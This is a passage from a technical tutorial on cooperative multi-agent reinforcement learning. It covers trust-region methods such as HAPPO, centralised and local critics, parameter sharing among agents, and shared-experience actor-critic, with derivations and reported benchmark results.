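The first term is the advantage of agent 1's action, averaged over what agent 2 might do. The second is the advantage of agent 2's action, given what agent 1 did. In the breakfast game with even probabilities, the average payoff is 1, so cereal with milk has a joint advantage of 2. Agent 1's choice of cereal contributes 0.5, because it raises the expected payoff from 1 to 1.5. Agent 2's choice of milk contributes the other 1.5.

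Kuba and colleagues use this to prove a lower bound on the improvement in return. Each agent contributes one term to the bound, which is its expected gain, given the new policies of the agents before it, minus a penalty for how far its own policy moves. An agent that finds no improvement can keep its current policy, which makes its term zero, so the return never falls from one round to the next. If the agents update in random order, their policies can converge only to Nash equilibria, where no agent gains by changing its policy alone. The equilibrium they reach may not be the best one, as with the pair of actions worth 7 in the earlier matrix game.

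The proof covers an idealised algorithm that uses the exact value of every advantage. The algorithm's penalty on KL divergence is also too large for practical use. With $\gamma = 0.99$, its weight is 39,600 times the largest advantage, which would allow only tiny steps. HATRPO replaces the penalty with a limit on the average KL divergence, and HAPPO replaces it with clipping, so the guarantee does not fully apply to either.

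The agents also stop being independent during training, because they update in sequence instead of in parallel, they need an estimate of the joint advantage, and each agent's update depends on how the agents before it have changed. The old policies generated the data, so each agent reweights the samples to account for the earlier agents' updates. If agent 1 has raised the probability of cereal from 0.5 to 0.6, agent 2 multiplies the advantage by 1.2 in every sample with cereal and by 0.8 in every sample with pickles. These ratios multiply across agents, so if sixteen agents have each changed an action's probability by a fifth, the seventeenth agent's weights can range from 0.03 to 18.

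Le and Ta (2026), in *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates*, measured the effect in HAPPO. With advantages scaled so that the first agent's had a variance of 1, the variance for later agents reached about 100 in a simulated ant with eight agents and passed a million in a humanoid with seventeen. They cap the product of ratios at 1, so that earlier agents' changes can reduce a sample's weight but never increase it. The cap biases the estimate, which adds another penalty to the bound on improvement. They still prove that the idealised algorithm approaches a Nash equilibrium, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ after $K$ rounds.

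With the cap, the variance stayed near 1, and capped HATRPO did better than the original in all nine multi-agent MuJoCo tasks tested. The cap also helped HAPPO when data were scarce, improving its results in five of six tasks run with half the usual number of parallel simulations. It made little difference in simple particle tasks with at most three agents, as one would expect if the problem comes from multiplying many ratios.

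Shek, Shi and Tokekar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimisation*, address a different weakness: HATRPO gives every agent the same KL limit, even if one has much to gain from a large change and another has nothing to gain. They give the team a single KL budget instead. One version, HATRPO-G, repeatedly picks the agent with the highest expected gain per unit of KL divergence. The other, HATRPO-W, divides the budget among all agents at once. They report final performance 25.2% above HATRPO's for HATRPO-G and 22.5% for HATRPO-W, though HATRPO-G had a standard deviation 39% higher. HATRPO-G also needs more computation because it tries an update for every remaining agent before each pick. With eight agents, this can mean 36 trial updates per round instead of eight.

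### Convergence guarantees

Foerster and colleagues prove that COMA converges to a locally optimal policy, under assumptions that include a critic that learns much faster than the actors. The counterfactual baseline drops out of the proof first, because it does not depend on the agent's own action and so adds nothing to the average gradient. This leaves one term for each agent, and all of them contain the same factor $Q(s, \mathbf{a})$, so the logarithms combine:

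$$\sum_i \nabla \log \pi(a^i \mid h^i)\, Q(s, \mathbf{a}) = \nabla \log \Big(\prod_i \pi(a^i \mid h^i)\Big)\, Q(s, \mathbf{a})$$

The right-hand side is the policy gradient of a single agent that chooses the whole joint action, so an existing theorem about single-agent actor-critic methods completes the proof. The proof needs a centralised critic because, with local critics, each term would have its own factor $Q_i(h^i, a^i)$ and the sum would not combine into this gradient.

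Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) prove in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that an exact local critic gives each actor the same expected gradient as an exact centralised critic that sees all agents' histories, so using a local critic does not in itself point the actors in the wrong direction. A local critic averages over the other agents as it learns, whereas with a centralised critic this averaging happens across the actor's updates. They also point out that the COMA proof holds only if the agents observe the full state. Otherwise, the critic's estimates depend on the state while the actors' choices depend on their histories, and the single-agent theorem no longer applies.

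In *Approximate Global Convergence of Independent Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove that their algorithm for fully independent learners, independent natural actor-critic, comes close to the best joint policy overall and not just a local optimum, but with a remaining error that depends on how strongly the agents affect one another. All agents hold their policies fixed while their critics learn, so the critics don't have to track a moving target. Each agent then multiplies the probability of every action by $e^{\eta Q}$, where $Q$ is its critic's estimate for that action and $\eta$ is a step size, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

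The proof assumes a table entry for every local state and action, and a team reward that is the sum of individual rewards between 0 and 1. Jin and colleagues define a *dependence level* $\mathcal{E}$, which compares the true environment with the closest one in which each agent's next state depends only on its own state and action. It is the largest difference in transition probabilities between the two. For warehouse robots that never got in each other's way, $\mathcal{E}$ would be 0. The error in the final policy has two parts that vanish with more training and a third that does not:

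$$\frac{8 n \gamma\, \mathcal{E}}{(1-\gamma)^4}$$

This bound is very loose. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a team of $n$ agents can earn at most $10n$, and the permanent error term is smaller than $10n$ only if $\mathcal{E}$ is below about 0.00014. In practice the algorithm tolerates much more dependence. Jin and colleagues ran it 100 times on a small problem with three agents, two of which could act as a single learner. The three possible pairings had dependence levels of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and the pairing with the lowest level earned the most.

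### Why a centralised critic is not always better

If exact critics of both kinds give the same expected gradient, a centralised critic cannot by itself help actors to coordinate. Lyu and colleagues show this on the matrix game with payoffs of 7 and 11, known as the Climb Game:

| | Agent 1: A | Agent 1: B | Agent 1: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2: A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 2: B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
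| Agent 2: C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

When agent 2 chooses at random, action A gives agent 1 an average of −6.3 and action C gives 3.7, so agent 1 comes to favour C. A centralised critic soon learns that A with A is worth 11, but agent 1's update for action A still averages the payoffs of 11, −30 and 0 across agent 2's three actions, which again gives −6.3. In 50 runs of each method, actors with either kind of critic settled on C with C, worth 5. A single controller that chose both agents' actions always found A with A.

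Local and centralised critics do differ in variance. In the breakfast game with even probabilities, an exact local critic always values cereal at 1.5. An exact centralised critic values it at 3 when agent 2 has chosen milk and at 0 when agent 2 has chosen vodka. The average is the same, but the centralised critic makes the actor's updates noisier. Lyu and colleagues prove that, with exact critics, a centralised critic never gives the policy gradient a lower variance than a local one. The extra variance comes from the teammates' actions and, when agents see different things, from the teammates' observations. COMA uses a counterfactual baseline partly to reduce this noise.

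Critics are inexact during training, and a local critic's estimates tend to be more biased because it has to average over actions it cannot see while policies change. The choice is therefore between a less biased critic and lower-variance actor updates, and which matters more depends on the task.

A centralised critic can also be biased if it takes only the state as input. In Dec-Tiger, a standard test problem, two agents face two doors, one with treasure behind it and one with a tiger. They can listen for a noisy hint before they open one. Listening does not change what is behind the doors, so a state-only critic predicts the same return before and after, and the TD error gives the agent no credit for what it has heard. In 2024, Lyu and colleagues proved that this kind of bias can be arbitrarily large. For tasks where agents must gather information, they advise against state-only critics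 and recommend a critic that takes both the state and the histories, which avoids this bias. Its gradients are noisier in theory, but avoiding the bias is usually worth the extra noise in practice.

In 2021, Lyu and colleagues compared local and centralised critics that both used histories, mostly with 20 runs per method. The two performed about equally well in many tasks, including StarCraft, but the local critics did better in Dec-Tiger. There, teams with a centralised critic learned to open a door chosen in advance, without listening first. This avoids the penalty of 100 for opening different doors, but the agents can't reliably find the treasure. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to noisy updates, which made the policies too unstable for both agents to open the right door together. In a task where agents must catch a target simultaneously, the centralised critic fell further behind as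 the grid grew from 4×4 to 12×12.

### The StarCraft results of 2017

Early evidence strongly favoured centralised critics. Foerster and colleagues tested independent actor-critic against COMA and two intermediate methods in four StarCraft battles between equal teams. They cut each unit's field of view to its firing range, which made the task much harder. A simple script that runs forward and concentrates fire won 98% of five-marine battles with a full view but only 66% with the restricted view. All agents received the same reward, mainly for damage to the enemy. The table gives the average percentage of battles won late in training, over 35 trials per method.

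| Battle | Script | IAC, V-critic | IAC, Q-critic | Central V | Central Q and V | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 35 | 47 | 56 | 83 | 83 | 87 |
| 5 marines | 66 | 63 | 58 | 67 | 71 | 81 |
| 5 wraiths | 70 | 18 | 57 | 65 | 76 | 82 |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 63 | 27 | 19 | 36 | 39 | 47 |

"Central V" replaces the local V-critic with one that sees the global state. This raised the win rate by 36 percentage points with three marines and 47 with five wraiths, but by only 4 with five marines, where the 95% confidence intervals overlap. "Central Q and V" has a centralised critic but an ordinary baseline, so comparing it with COMA isolates the effect of the counterfactual baseline, which added between 4 and 10 points. With dragoons and zealots, the script had a higher win rate than every learning method.

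Every method in this experiment, including both versions of IAC, used full parameter sharing with agent ID. The results therefore compare kinds of critic, and don't show whether agents should share parameters or have separate networks. The critics also differed in design. The IAC critics used the same early layers as the actor, while the centralised critics had their own networks.

### Independent PPO and later comparisons

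Three years later, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that independent learning could match or beat methods with centralised information. They ran IPPO on StarCraft II battles against the built-in opponent at its strongest level, with mild tuning for each map. On three difficult maps, IPPO clearly beat QMIX, a leading method that learns a team value by combining individual agents' values. They also compared it with MAPPO, which is PPO with a centralised critic. The figures are median win rates after 10 million steps.

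| Map | IPPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| corridor | 80 | 0 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 60 | 9 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 90 | 80 |
| 3m | 100 | 100 |
| 2m_vs_1z | 100 | 100 |

The MAPPO figures come from an early anonymous paper, so implementation differences may explain some of the gap. But Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also tested their own implementation with a critic that took the full state as input, and this version did substantially worse on several hard maps. In 2021, Kuba and colleagues reported that both IPPO and MAPPO won every battle on most maps, which suggests that the early results understated MAPPO's performance.

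IPPO's agents also shared parameters, so its success shows that local critics can be good enough in StarCraft, but doesn't show that separate networks can be. Clipping was essential, because without it the method is a version of IAC, and it did poorly on all six maps where the researchers removed clipping. IPPO also did not overcome the coordination problem of the Climb Game. In a hunting task that penalised agents for attacking alone, it failed in the way that independent learners typically do. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that StarCraft avoids this problem because a battle takes many steps, so agents can coordinate gradually instead of having to switch together in a single move.

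More recent comparisons mostly concern methods with separate actors and centralised training. Kuba and colleagues found that their methods, HATRPO and HAPPO, beat IPPO and MAPPO in multi-agent MuJoCo, but their methods used separate networks while IPPO and MAPPO shared parameters. The advantage could have come from the sequential updates in HATRPO and HAPPO or from the separate networks, which could help because different parts of a robot's body may need different policies.

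Le and Ta removed this ambiguity in their main experiments by giving every method separate parameters, including MAPPO. On three very hard StarCraft maps, capped HAPPO came first on two. MAPPO was slightly ahead on the third, where 27 marines face 30 and the original HAPPO was unstable. Simultaneous updates can therefore compete with sequential ones in a large team of identical units. Neither Le and Ta nor Shek and colleagues included IPPO among their baselines, all of which had some form of centralised critic. Their results therefore compare ways of coordinating updates, but don't show how well agents with separate networks and purely local critics would have done.

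## How one network is trained for all agents

The update for full sharing can be derived from the update for separate networks by requiring the agents' parameters $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_N$ to all equal a single set $\theta$.

### The shared gradient is a sum

Let $J(\theta_1, \dots, \theta_N)$ be the team's expected return when each agent has its own parameters. Under full sharing, every $\theta_i$ is a copy of $\theta$, so a small change to $\theta$ changes all $N$ copies at once. The chain rule adds up their effects:

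$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta, \dots, \theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_{\theta_i} J(\theta_1, \dots, \theta_N)\Big|_{\theta_1 = \dots = \theta_N = \theta}$$

The product game from the previous section gives a quick check. With separate means, the expected reward is $\mu^1\mu^2$, so agent 1's gradient is $\mu^2$ and agent 2's is $\mu^1$. If both agents draw their numbers from one distribution with mean $\mu$, the gradients add up to $2\mu$, which is the derivative of the expected reward $\mu\cdot\mu$.

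The same rule applies wherever a network uses one number in several places. *Coagent Networks* (Kostas, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) proves it for networks whose units are small reinforcement learners. It also gives the example of a network that applies a nine-parameter image filter at 64 positions. The network has 576 places for a parameter but only nine numbers to learn, and the gradient for each number is the sum of 64 terms.

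With the actor-critic estimates in place of the exact gradients, one step of shared training is

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi + \beta \sum_i \delta^i_t\, \nabla V(h^i_t; \phi), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_i \delta^i_t\, \nabla \log \pi(a^i_t \mid h^i_t; \theta)$$

In the pseudocode for separate networks, the loop over agents now accumulates gradients, and the parameters change only after the loop has finished:

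```
g_φ = 0,  g_θ = 0
for each agent i:
    receive reward r_i and observation o_i
    h_next = h_i with a_i and o_i appended
    v_next = 0 if the episode has ended, else V(h_next ; φ)
    δ_i    = r_i + γ · v_next − V(h_i ; φ)
    g_φ    = g_φ + δ_i · ∇V(h_i ; φ)
    g_θ    = g_θ + δ_i · ∇log π(a_i | h_i ; θ)
    h_i    = h_next
φ = φ + β · g_φ
θ = θ + α · g_θ
```

Suppose the two agents from the earlier worked example share their networks, and the critic's predictions for their different histories again give TD errors of 1.7 and −0.3. Suppose also that the policy has a single parameter, the log-odds of moving forward, and that both agents moved forward. Their contributions to the gradient are $1.7 \times 0.5 = 0.85$ and $-0.3 \times 0.5 = -0.15$, which sum to 0.70. With a learning rate of 0.1, the probability of moving forward rises from 0.5 to about 0.517 for both agents, even though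 agent 2's TD error was negative. A network with thousands of parameters can produce different outputs for the two histories, so the agents' updates rarely conflict this directly.

Some implementations average over agents instead of summing. The average gradient points in the same direction as the sum but is $N$ times smaller, so with plain gradient steps, averaging is equivalent to dividing the learning rate by $N$. Chu and Ye (2017), in *Parameter Sharing Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient for Cooperative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, pick one agent at random for each update, which gives the average gradient in expectation.

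When each agent has its own reward, the sum above is no longer the gradient of the team's total return, $\sum_i J^i$, where $J^i$ is agent $i$'s expected return. Any agent's actions may affect any other agent's return, so the full gradient has $N^2$ terms, one for each agent's effect on each agent's return. Le and Ta (2026), in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, point out that learning from individual rewards drops all the cross-agent terms. With four robots, this leaves 4 terms out of 16. Sharing parameters doesn't restore the other 12, so a robot that blocks an aisle still gets no signal from the other robots' deliveries that it delays.

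### Why the pooled data are on-policy

The plain policy gradient needs data from the current policy. In shared training, robot 2's action came from $\pi(\cdot \mid h^2; \theta)$, the same function that the update will change, so its experience is on-policy for the shared network. The same is true of every other robot, which is why Christianos and colleagues could train their shared-network baseline on all agents' data without any correction. If the network also receives an agent ID, robot 2's samples are on-policy for the policy with robot 2's ID, and they affect robot 1 only through the shared weights.

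Methods that reuse a batch compare the new shared policy with the old one. Gupta and colleagues did this with a trust region method, maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi(a \mid o, m; \theta)}{\pi(a \mid o, m; \theta^{\text{old}})}\, A(o, m, a)\right]$$

over the trajectories of all agents together, where $m$ is the agent's index. A single limit on KL divergence, 0.01 in their experiments, applies to the shared policy.

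Even when the updates are pooled, a local critic's TD error for robot 2 uses robot 2's history and reward and none of robot 1's observations. The robots' data are combined only in the sums $g_\phi$ and $g_\theta$. Foerster and colleagues called their actor-critic independent in this sense, although its agents share parameters.

### What agents can share

Actor and critic need not follow the same arrangement.

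| Shared | Separate | Suits tasks where |
|---|---|---|
| actor and critic | nothing | agents are interchangeable or have the same reward |
| actor | critics | agents should behave alike but have different rewards |
| critic | actors | agents have the same reward but need different behaviour |
| early layers | one output head per agent | agents can use the same features in different ways |

A shared local critic that doesn't receive an agent ID makes the same prediction for all agents with the same history. If a robot rewarded for red shelves and a robot rewarded for blue shelves have identical histories, the critic can at best learn an average of their returns, which is too high for one robot and too low for the other.

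Chu and Ye tested several of these options on MADDPG, where every agent has its own centralised critic. Both the number of critics and the size of each critic's input grow with the number of agents, so the total parameter count grows quadratically. In one task, two-legged walkers carried a package together, but their rewards were not equal and the agents were not interchangeable. Sharing only the actor scored about as well as the original MADDPG, while sharing both the actor and the critic did badly. A critic with shared early layers and one head per agent also did badly, which Chu and Ye attributed to poor shared features. They expected this design to work better with raw images, where all agents need similar visual processing.

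When agents share only some layers, the summed gradient applies only to those layers. The smallest example that Kostas and colleagues give has three parameter positions, two of which hold the same number. If the gradients at the three positions are $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$, the learner updates the unshared number with $g_1$ and the shared number with $g_2 + g_3$. Similarly, it updates a weight in an agent's own output head using only that agent's data, and a weight in the shared layers using the sum of the gradients from all agents.

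When an actor and a critic share their early layers, agents can also share these layers with one another, as in the experiments of Foerster and colleagues. In a team of five marines, the shared weights therefore received ten gradients, five from the policy and five from the value estimates.

### Sharing experience and centralising the critic

Agents can learn from each other's data without sharing parameters. In *shared experience actor-critic* (SEAC), the method that Christianos and colleagues introduced in 2020, every agent has separate networks but trains on all agents' trajectories. Agent $k$'s actions did not come from agent $i$'s policy, so agent $i$ has to weight them by

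$$\frac{\pi(a^k_t \mid h^k_t; \theta_i)}{\pi(a^k_t \mid h^k_t; \theta_k)}$$

If agent $k$ took an action with probability 0.8, and agent $i$ would have taken it with probability 0.2, the sample gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 in agent $i$'s update. In full sharing, $\theta_i$ and $\theta_k$ are the same, so the weight is always 1. SEAC's agents can learn different policies from the same data because their networks start with different random parameters.

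Q-learning needs no such weights, because it can learn from actions taken by any policy. In *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), all agents share one Q-network and one store of 100,000 transitions for training.

A centralised critic, by contrast, doesn't let agents learn from each other's actions. Christianos and colleagues note that an agent in MADDPG reinforces only actions it tried itself, even though its critic receives every agent's actions as input. SEAC lets an agent reinforce an action that only a teammate has tried.

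### How agents with one network can act differently

Even without IDs, agents that share a network rarely all act the same way, because their observations differ. A recurrent network also keeps a memory of past observations, so two robots at the same spot may act differently because they arrived by different routes. Even agents with identical histories may randomly draw different actions from the same probabilities, and if their memories include those actions, their histories differ from then on.

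An agent ID provides a difference from the start. To see how it works, consider the first layer of a network that receives an observation $o$ and a one-hot ID. Before the activation function, the layer computes

$$W o + u_i + b$$

where $W$ and $b$ are common to all agents and $u_i$ is the column of weights that belongs to agent $i$'s slot. The ID therefore gives each agent its own offset in the first layer, and everything else is common. Only agent $i$'s samples produce a gradient for $u_i$, since every other agent has a zero in that slot. Strictly speaking, then, full sharing with a one-hot ID leaves each agent a few parameters of its own.

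The label can also describe an agent's job instead of naming the agent. In *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (2026), several policies share actor-critic weights, and each receives a vector describing its target. In a simulated cat-feeding task, the vector gives a feeding request's position and the time left to serve it. An agent with a new request needs only a new vector, whereas a one-hot ID has no slot for an agent that joins later.

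### One policy can represent any set of policies

Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020), in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an ID removes any limit on what a single policy can represent. Suppose first that no two agents can ever receive the same observation. Every observation then reveals which agent received it, so one policy can look up the agent and apply that agent's individual policy. If agents can receive the same observations, attaching the agent's index to each one makes them distinct. For any individual policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_N$, the combined policy is

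$$\pi\big(a \mid (o, i)\big) = \pi_i(a \mid o)$$

for the actions open to agent $i$, and 0 for all others. This covers the best set of individual policies too, however little they have in common.

A network also needs inputs and outputs of a fixed size, which is a problem if agents have different sensors or different numbers of actions. Terry and colleagues solve this by padding shorter observations with zeros until all are as long as the longest. For actions, the network could have a separate output for every action that any agent can take, but it needs fewer outputs if it has only as many as the largest action set and each agent ignores the ones it doesn't use. The program then has to rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. With three agents that have 5, 8 and 4 actions and none in common, this takes 8 outputs instead of 17. The same output can then mean "load" for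 one agent and "heal" for another, so the network depends on the agent's ID, or some other clue in the observation, to give the output the right meaning.

The paper's proof about agent IDs shows that a suitable policy exists, but not that gradient training will find it. The proof constructs the policy by lookup, with no learning rule and no network of limited size. The abstract's claim that agent IDs enable "convergence to optimal policies" therefore goes further than the proof. *Meta-Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast Adaptation of Interactive Policies* (2026) acknowledges a related risk, that sharing one network with a one-hot index among simulated vehicles may exclude the best solution, although its simulations showed no loss in performance. Other experiments have found clear losses, even in tasks that separate networks learn easily.

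### Counting the parameters

In 2021, Christianos and colleagues ran a version of blind-particle spread with 200 agents in four groups of 50. Each group had its own colour and its own kind of observation. The table shows the size of the policy networks for such a team, based on the about 18,000 parameters they report for a network with two layers of 128 units in a smaller test.

| Arrangement | Networks | Parameters |
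|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 200 | 3,600,000 |
| One network per group | 4 | 72,000 |
| Full sharing | 1 | 18,000 |
| Full sharing with one-hot ID | 1 | about 44,000 |

The count in the last row is larger because each of the 200 ID slots has a weight to each of 128 units, which adds 25,600 parameters. For a team this big, these weights make up more than half of the network's parameters. Separate critics of the same size would double the counts in the first three rows.

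Christianos and colleagues found separate networks infeasible for this task. Running and updating 200 small networks at every step is a greater burden than storing them, and a single network can process all 200 observations as one batch. Storage is unlikely to have been the obstacle, since 3.6 million parameters at four bytes each take up only 14.4 megabytes.

### Sequential updates with a shared network

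Parameter sharing conflicts with HAPPO's sequential updates, because their guarantee assumes that each agent's policy stays fixed after its turn. With one shared network, updating agent 2 also changes agent 1's policy, so the improvement calculated for agent 1 may no longer hold.

The changes can also accumulate. Suppose both agents in the product game share a mean of 0.25, and the KL limit of 0.5 again allows a move of 1. Agent 1's turn takes the mean to 1.25. If agent 2 measures its limit from there, its turn takes the mean to 2.25. Both policies have then moved by 2, which is a KL divergence of 2, four times the limit. Eight agents pushing in the same direction would reach a KL divergence of 32. The long move helps in this game, but in general the advantage estimates come from the old policy's data and become unreliable far from that policy. *FP3O* (Feng, Xing and colleagues, 2023) reports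 this build-up in HAPPO trained with full sharing on a StarCraft map with eight agents. The KL divergence grew over the turns and was especially large for agents 6 and 7.

Their alternative, full-pipeline PPO (FP3O), avoids a fixed order. HAPPO's method of splitting the joint advantage can start with any agent. In the breakfast game, for example, the contributions to cereal with milk add up to 2 whether the calculation starts with the cereal or the milk. FP3O therefore starts a separate calculation, or pipeline, from each agent and optimises them all in parallel.

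Each round begins with an *independent step*, in which every agent improves its policy using its share of the joint advantage and ignores the others' changes. In the *dependent step*, each pipeline then improves the policy of one other agent, taking the results of the independent step into account. The pipelines and agents are paired so that each agent's policy is improved exactly once in this step. If agents share parameters, both steps maximise the average of all the objectives, so the network is updated for all agents jointly rather than for one after another.

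Feng and colleagues prove that the return never falls from one round to the next, whatever the agents share. The proof assumes a team reward and agents that choose their actions separately. As with HAPPO, the practical algorithm only approximates the method in the proof, because it replaces the KL penalty with clipping, uses the policies from the independent step in place of policies that are still changing, and skips the dependent step if a test on the estimated advantages fails.

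They compared the algorithms under three arrangements. The table gives median win rates on a StarCraft map where five marines face six.

| Method | Full sharing | Separate last layers only | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP3O | 93.8 | 93.8 | 90.6 |
| HAPPO | 18.8 | 31.3 | 68.8 |
| MAPPO | 81.3 | 87.5 | 62.5 |
| IPPO | 62.5 | 90.6 | 62.5 |

HAPPO lost 50 percentage points under full sharing, while MAPPO and IPPO lost nothing. Since MAPPO and IPPO have no comparable guarantee under any of the arrangements, this suggests that the repeated turns hurt HAPPO more than the missing guarantee did. The damage also depends on the task, as HAPPO won 96.9% of battles on the map "corridor" with either full sharing or separate networks. FP3O was usually the best method, but MAPPO beat it on corridor by 93.8% to 90.6% when the agents had separate last layers.

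Unlike those in the previous section, these experiments also compare local and centralised critics when every agent has its own network. On the marine map, IPPO and MAPPO tied at 62.5%. In multi-agent MuJoCo, the centralised critic was often far better. For example, with two agents controlling a walking robot, MAPPO scored 2,303 and IPPO scored 406.

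## Why sharing speeds learning

A team can learn faster if it needs fewer environment steps to reach a given return or less computing time per step. Parameter sharing can help in both ways, but it changes several things at once. The network receives more data for each update, its gradient becomes less noisy, a rare reward changes every agent's policy, the agents improve at the same rate, and there are fewer parameters to update. A plain comparison of shared and separate networks cannot show which of these changes matters most. Shared experience actor-critic (SEAC), in which agents pool their experience but keep their own networks, helps separate the effect of sharing data from the effect of sharing parameters.

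### More data and less noise

In the SEAC experiments, each robot with its own network learned from 20 transitions per update. When four robots share one network, it learns from all 80 of their transitions without extra simulator steps.

More data make the gradient estimate less noisy, but how much less depends on how similar the agents' estimates are. Let $g_i$ be the estimate from agent $i$'s data for one parameter of the network. Suppose that each $g_i$ has variance $\sigma^2$ and that each pair of agents has correlation $\rho$. The variance of the mean is

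$$\text{Var}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i\Big) = \frac{1}{n^2}\Big(\sum_i \text{Var}(g_i) + \sum_{i \neq j} \text{Cov}(g_i, g_j)\Big)$$

The first sum has $n$ terms of size $\sigma^2$, and the second has $n(n-1)$ terms of size $\rho\sigma^2$. Therefore

$$\text{Var}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i\Big) = \frac{\sigma^2\,(1 + (n-1)\rho)}{n}$$

The table gives this variance as a multiple of $\sigma^2$.

| Agents | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.5$ | $\rho = 1$ |
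|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.505 | 1 |

With ten uncorrelated agents, the variance falls to a tenth of its single-agent value. With a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$ between agents, it falls only to 0.55 of that value, the same as with about 1.8 uncorrelated agents, and adding more agents cannot bring it below 0.5.

A foraging example shows where the correlation comes from. Two agents each stand next to food and try to load it with probability 0.5. As in the earlier examples, the policy has a single parameter, and the derivative of the log-probability is 0.5 for loading and −0.5 for not loading. If each agent has its own item and its own reward of 1, its gradient sample is 0.5 when it loads and 0 when it doesn't. The two samples are independent, so averaging them halves the variance, from 0.0625 to about 0.031. Now suppose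 there is one heavy item that the agents can only load together, and each receives a reward of 1 for loading it. Both samples are 0.5 if both agents load and 0 otherwise, so $\rho = 1$ and the second agent's sample adds no information.

Running more copies of the environment also reduces noise, and does so more reliably, because separate copies produce independent episodes. But each copy requires extra simulation, whereas the teammates' data come from steps that the team takes anyway.

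The formula describes only the noise around the average gradient. If the agents need different changes to their policies, pooling can give a precise estimate of a direction that suits none of them.

### Rare rewards

When rewards are very rare, most gradient samples carry no information about the task, so learning speed depends on how soon each network learns from a success. Suppose a robot that moves at random has a 1% chance of making a delivery in an episode, and that four robots' chances are independent. The first delivery by any of them comes after about 25 episodes on average. This delivery changes all four robots' policies if they share a network, but only one robot's policy if their networks are separate. With separate networks, the last of the four makes its first delivery after about 208 episodes on average, if nothing else has helped it in the meantime.

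This difference remains with a team reward. Every robot receives the reward when one of them delivers, but a robot with its own network can only reinforce what it was doing at the time, which may have been turning on the spot. A shared network also learns from the observations and actions of the robot that made the delivery.

### Sharing data without sharing parameters

In SEAC, each agent adds its teammates' experience to its own loss. For agent $i$'s actor, the loss is

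$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_i) = -\,\delta^{ii}_t \log \pi(a^i_t \mid h^i_t; \theta_i) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{k \neq i} w^{ik}_t\, \delta^{ik}_t \log \pi(a^k_t \mid h^k_t; \theta_i)$$

where $w^{ik}_t$ is the importance weight from the previous section, agent $i$'s probability of the action divided by agent $k$'s, and

$$\delta^{ik}_t = r^k_t + \gamma V(h^k_{t+1}; \phi_i) - V(h^k_t; \phi_i)$$

The first term is the ordinary independent actor-critic (IAC) loss. Each further term uses agent $k$'s history, action and reward, but agent $i$'s critic judges the result, so $\delta^{ik}$ is agent $i$'s TD error for what happened to agent $k$. The critic's loss has the same structure, with squared TD errors:

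$$\mathcal{L}(\phi_i) = (\delta^{ii}_t)^2 + \lambda \sum_{k \neq i} w^{ik}_t\, (\delta^{ik}_t)^2$$

Suppose robot 2 carries a requested shelf onto the workstation and receives a reward of 1. Robot 2 moved forward with probability 0.4, and robot 1 would have done so in the same position with probability 0.3, so the weight is $0.3/0.4 = 0.75$. If robot 1's critic still predicts 0 everywhere, the TD error is 1. With one parameter for the log-odds of moving forward and a learning rate of 0.1, the log-odds rise by $0.1 \times 0.75 \times 1 \times 0.7 = 0.0525$. Robot 1's probability of moving forward then rises from 0.30 to about 0.31, whereas in IAC robot 1 would have learned nothing from this delivery.

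The factor $\lambda$ sets how much weight the loss gives to teammates' experience. Christianos and colleagues set it to 1 and found similar results over a wide range of values. Setting it to 0 turns SEAC into IAC. Their derivation of the loss assumes that swapping two agents leaves the task unchanged and that each agent can treat its reward as depending only on its own action. The first assumption restricts SEAC to roughly the same homogeneous teams for which parameter sharing is most natural.

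Christianos and colleagues compared three learners on ten sparse-reward tasks in four environments, with five random seeds each. In IAC, each agent had its own network and learned only from its own data. SEAC also gave each agent its own network but trained it on every agent's data. The third learner was a single shared network trained on every agent's data. The table gives average final returns. In the warehouse, the return is the number of deliveries in 500 steps, and in foraging it is the fraction of food collected.

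| Task | IAC | Shared network | SEAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse 10×20, four robots | 13.75 | 9.53 | 23.96 |
| Warehouse 10×11, four robots | 40.10 | 36.79 | 45.11 |
| Foraging 15×15, three agents | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Foraging 8×8, two agents must cooperate | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Catching prey, three predators | −0.04 | −0.04 | 1.93 |

In the larger warehouse, SEAC made 1.7 times as many deliveries as IAC. Both methods gave each robot its own network, so the gain came from the extra data. SEAC made 2.5 times as many deliveries as the shared network, which trained on the same pool of data, so using one set of parameters for all the robots lowered the final return. The standard deviations across seeds were between 0.8 and 1.9 deliveries, much smaller than these gaps. In the smaller warehouse, where robots find rewards more easily, the ranges for SEAC and IAC overlap.

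In the warehouse, SEAC's returns began to rise after roughly $1/N$ of the steps that IAC needed, where $N$ is the number of robots, as one would expect if the first few deliveries are the main obstacle. SEAC at first learned about as quickly as the shared network, which Christianos and colleagues attribute to the strong learning direction that the combined gradients provide. The shared network then levelled off while SEAC kept improving. They explain that identical policies limit how well robots can coordinate, whereas SEAC's robots can develop small differences. The importance weights fit this explanation. In a warehouse task with two robots, the weights centred on 1 and mostly stayed between 0.5 and 1.5, so the policies were similar but not identical.

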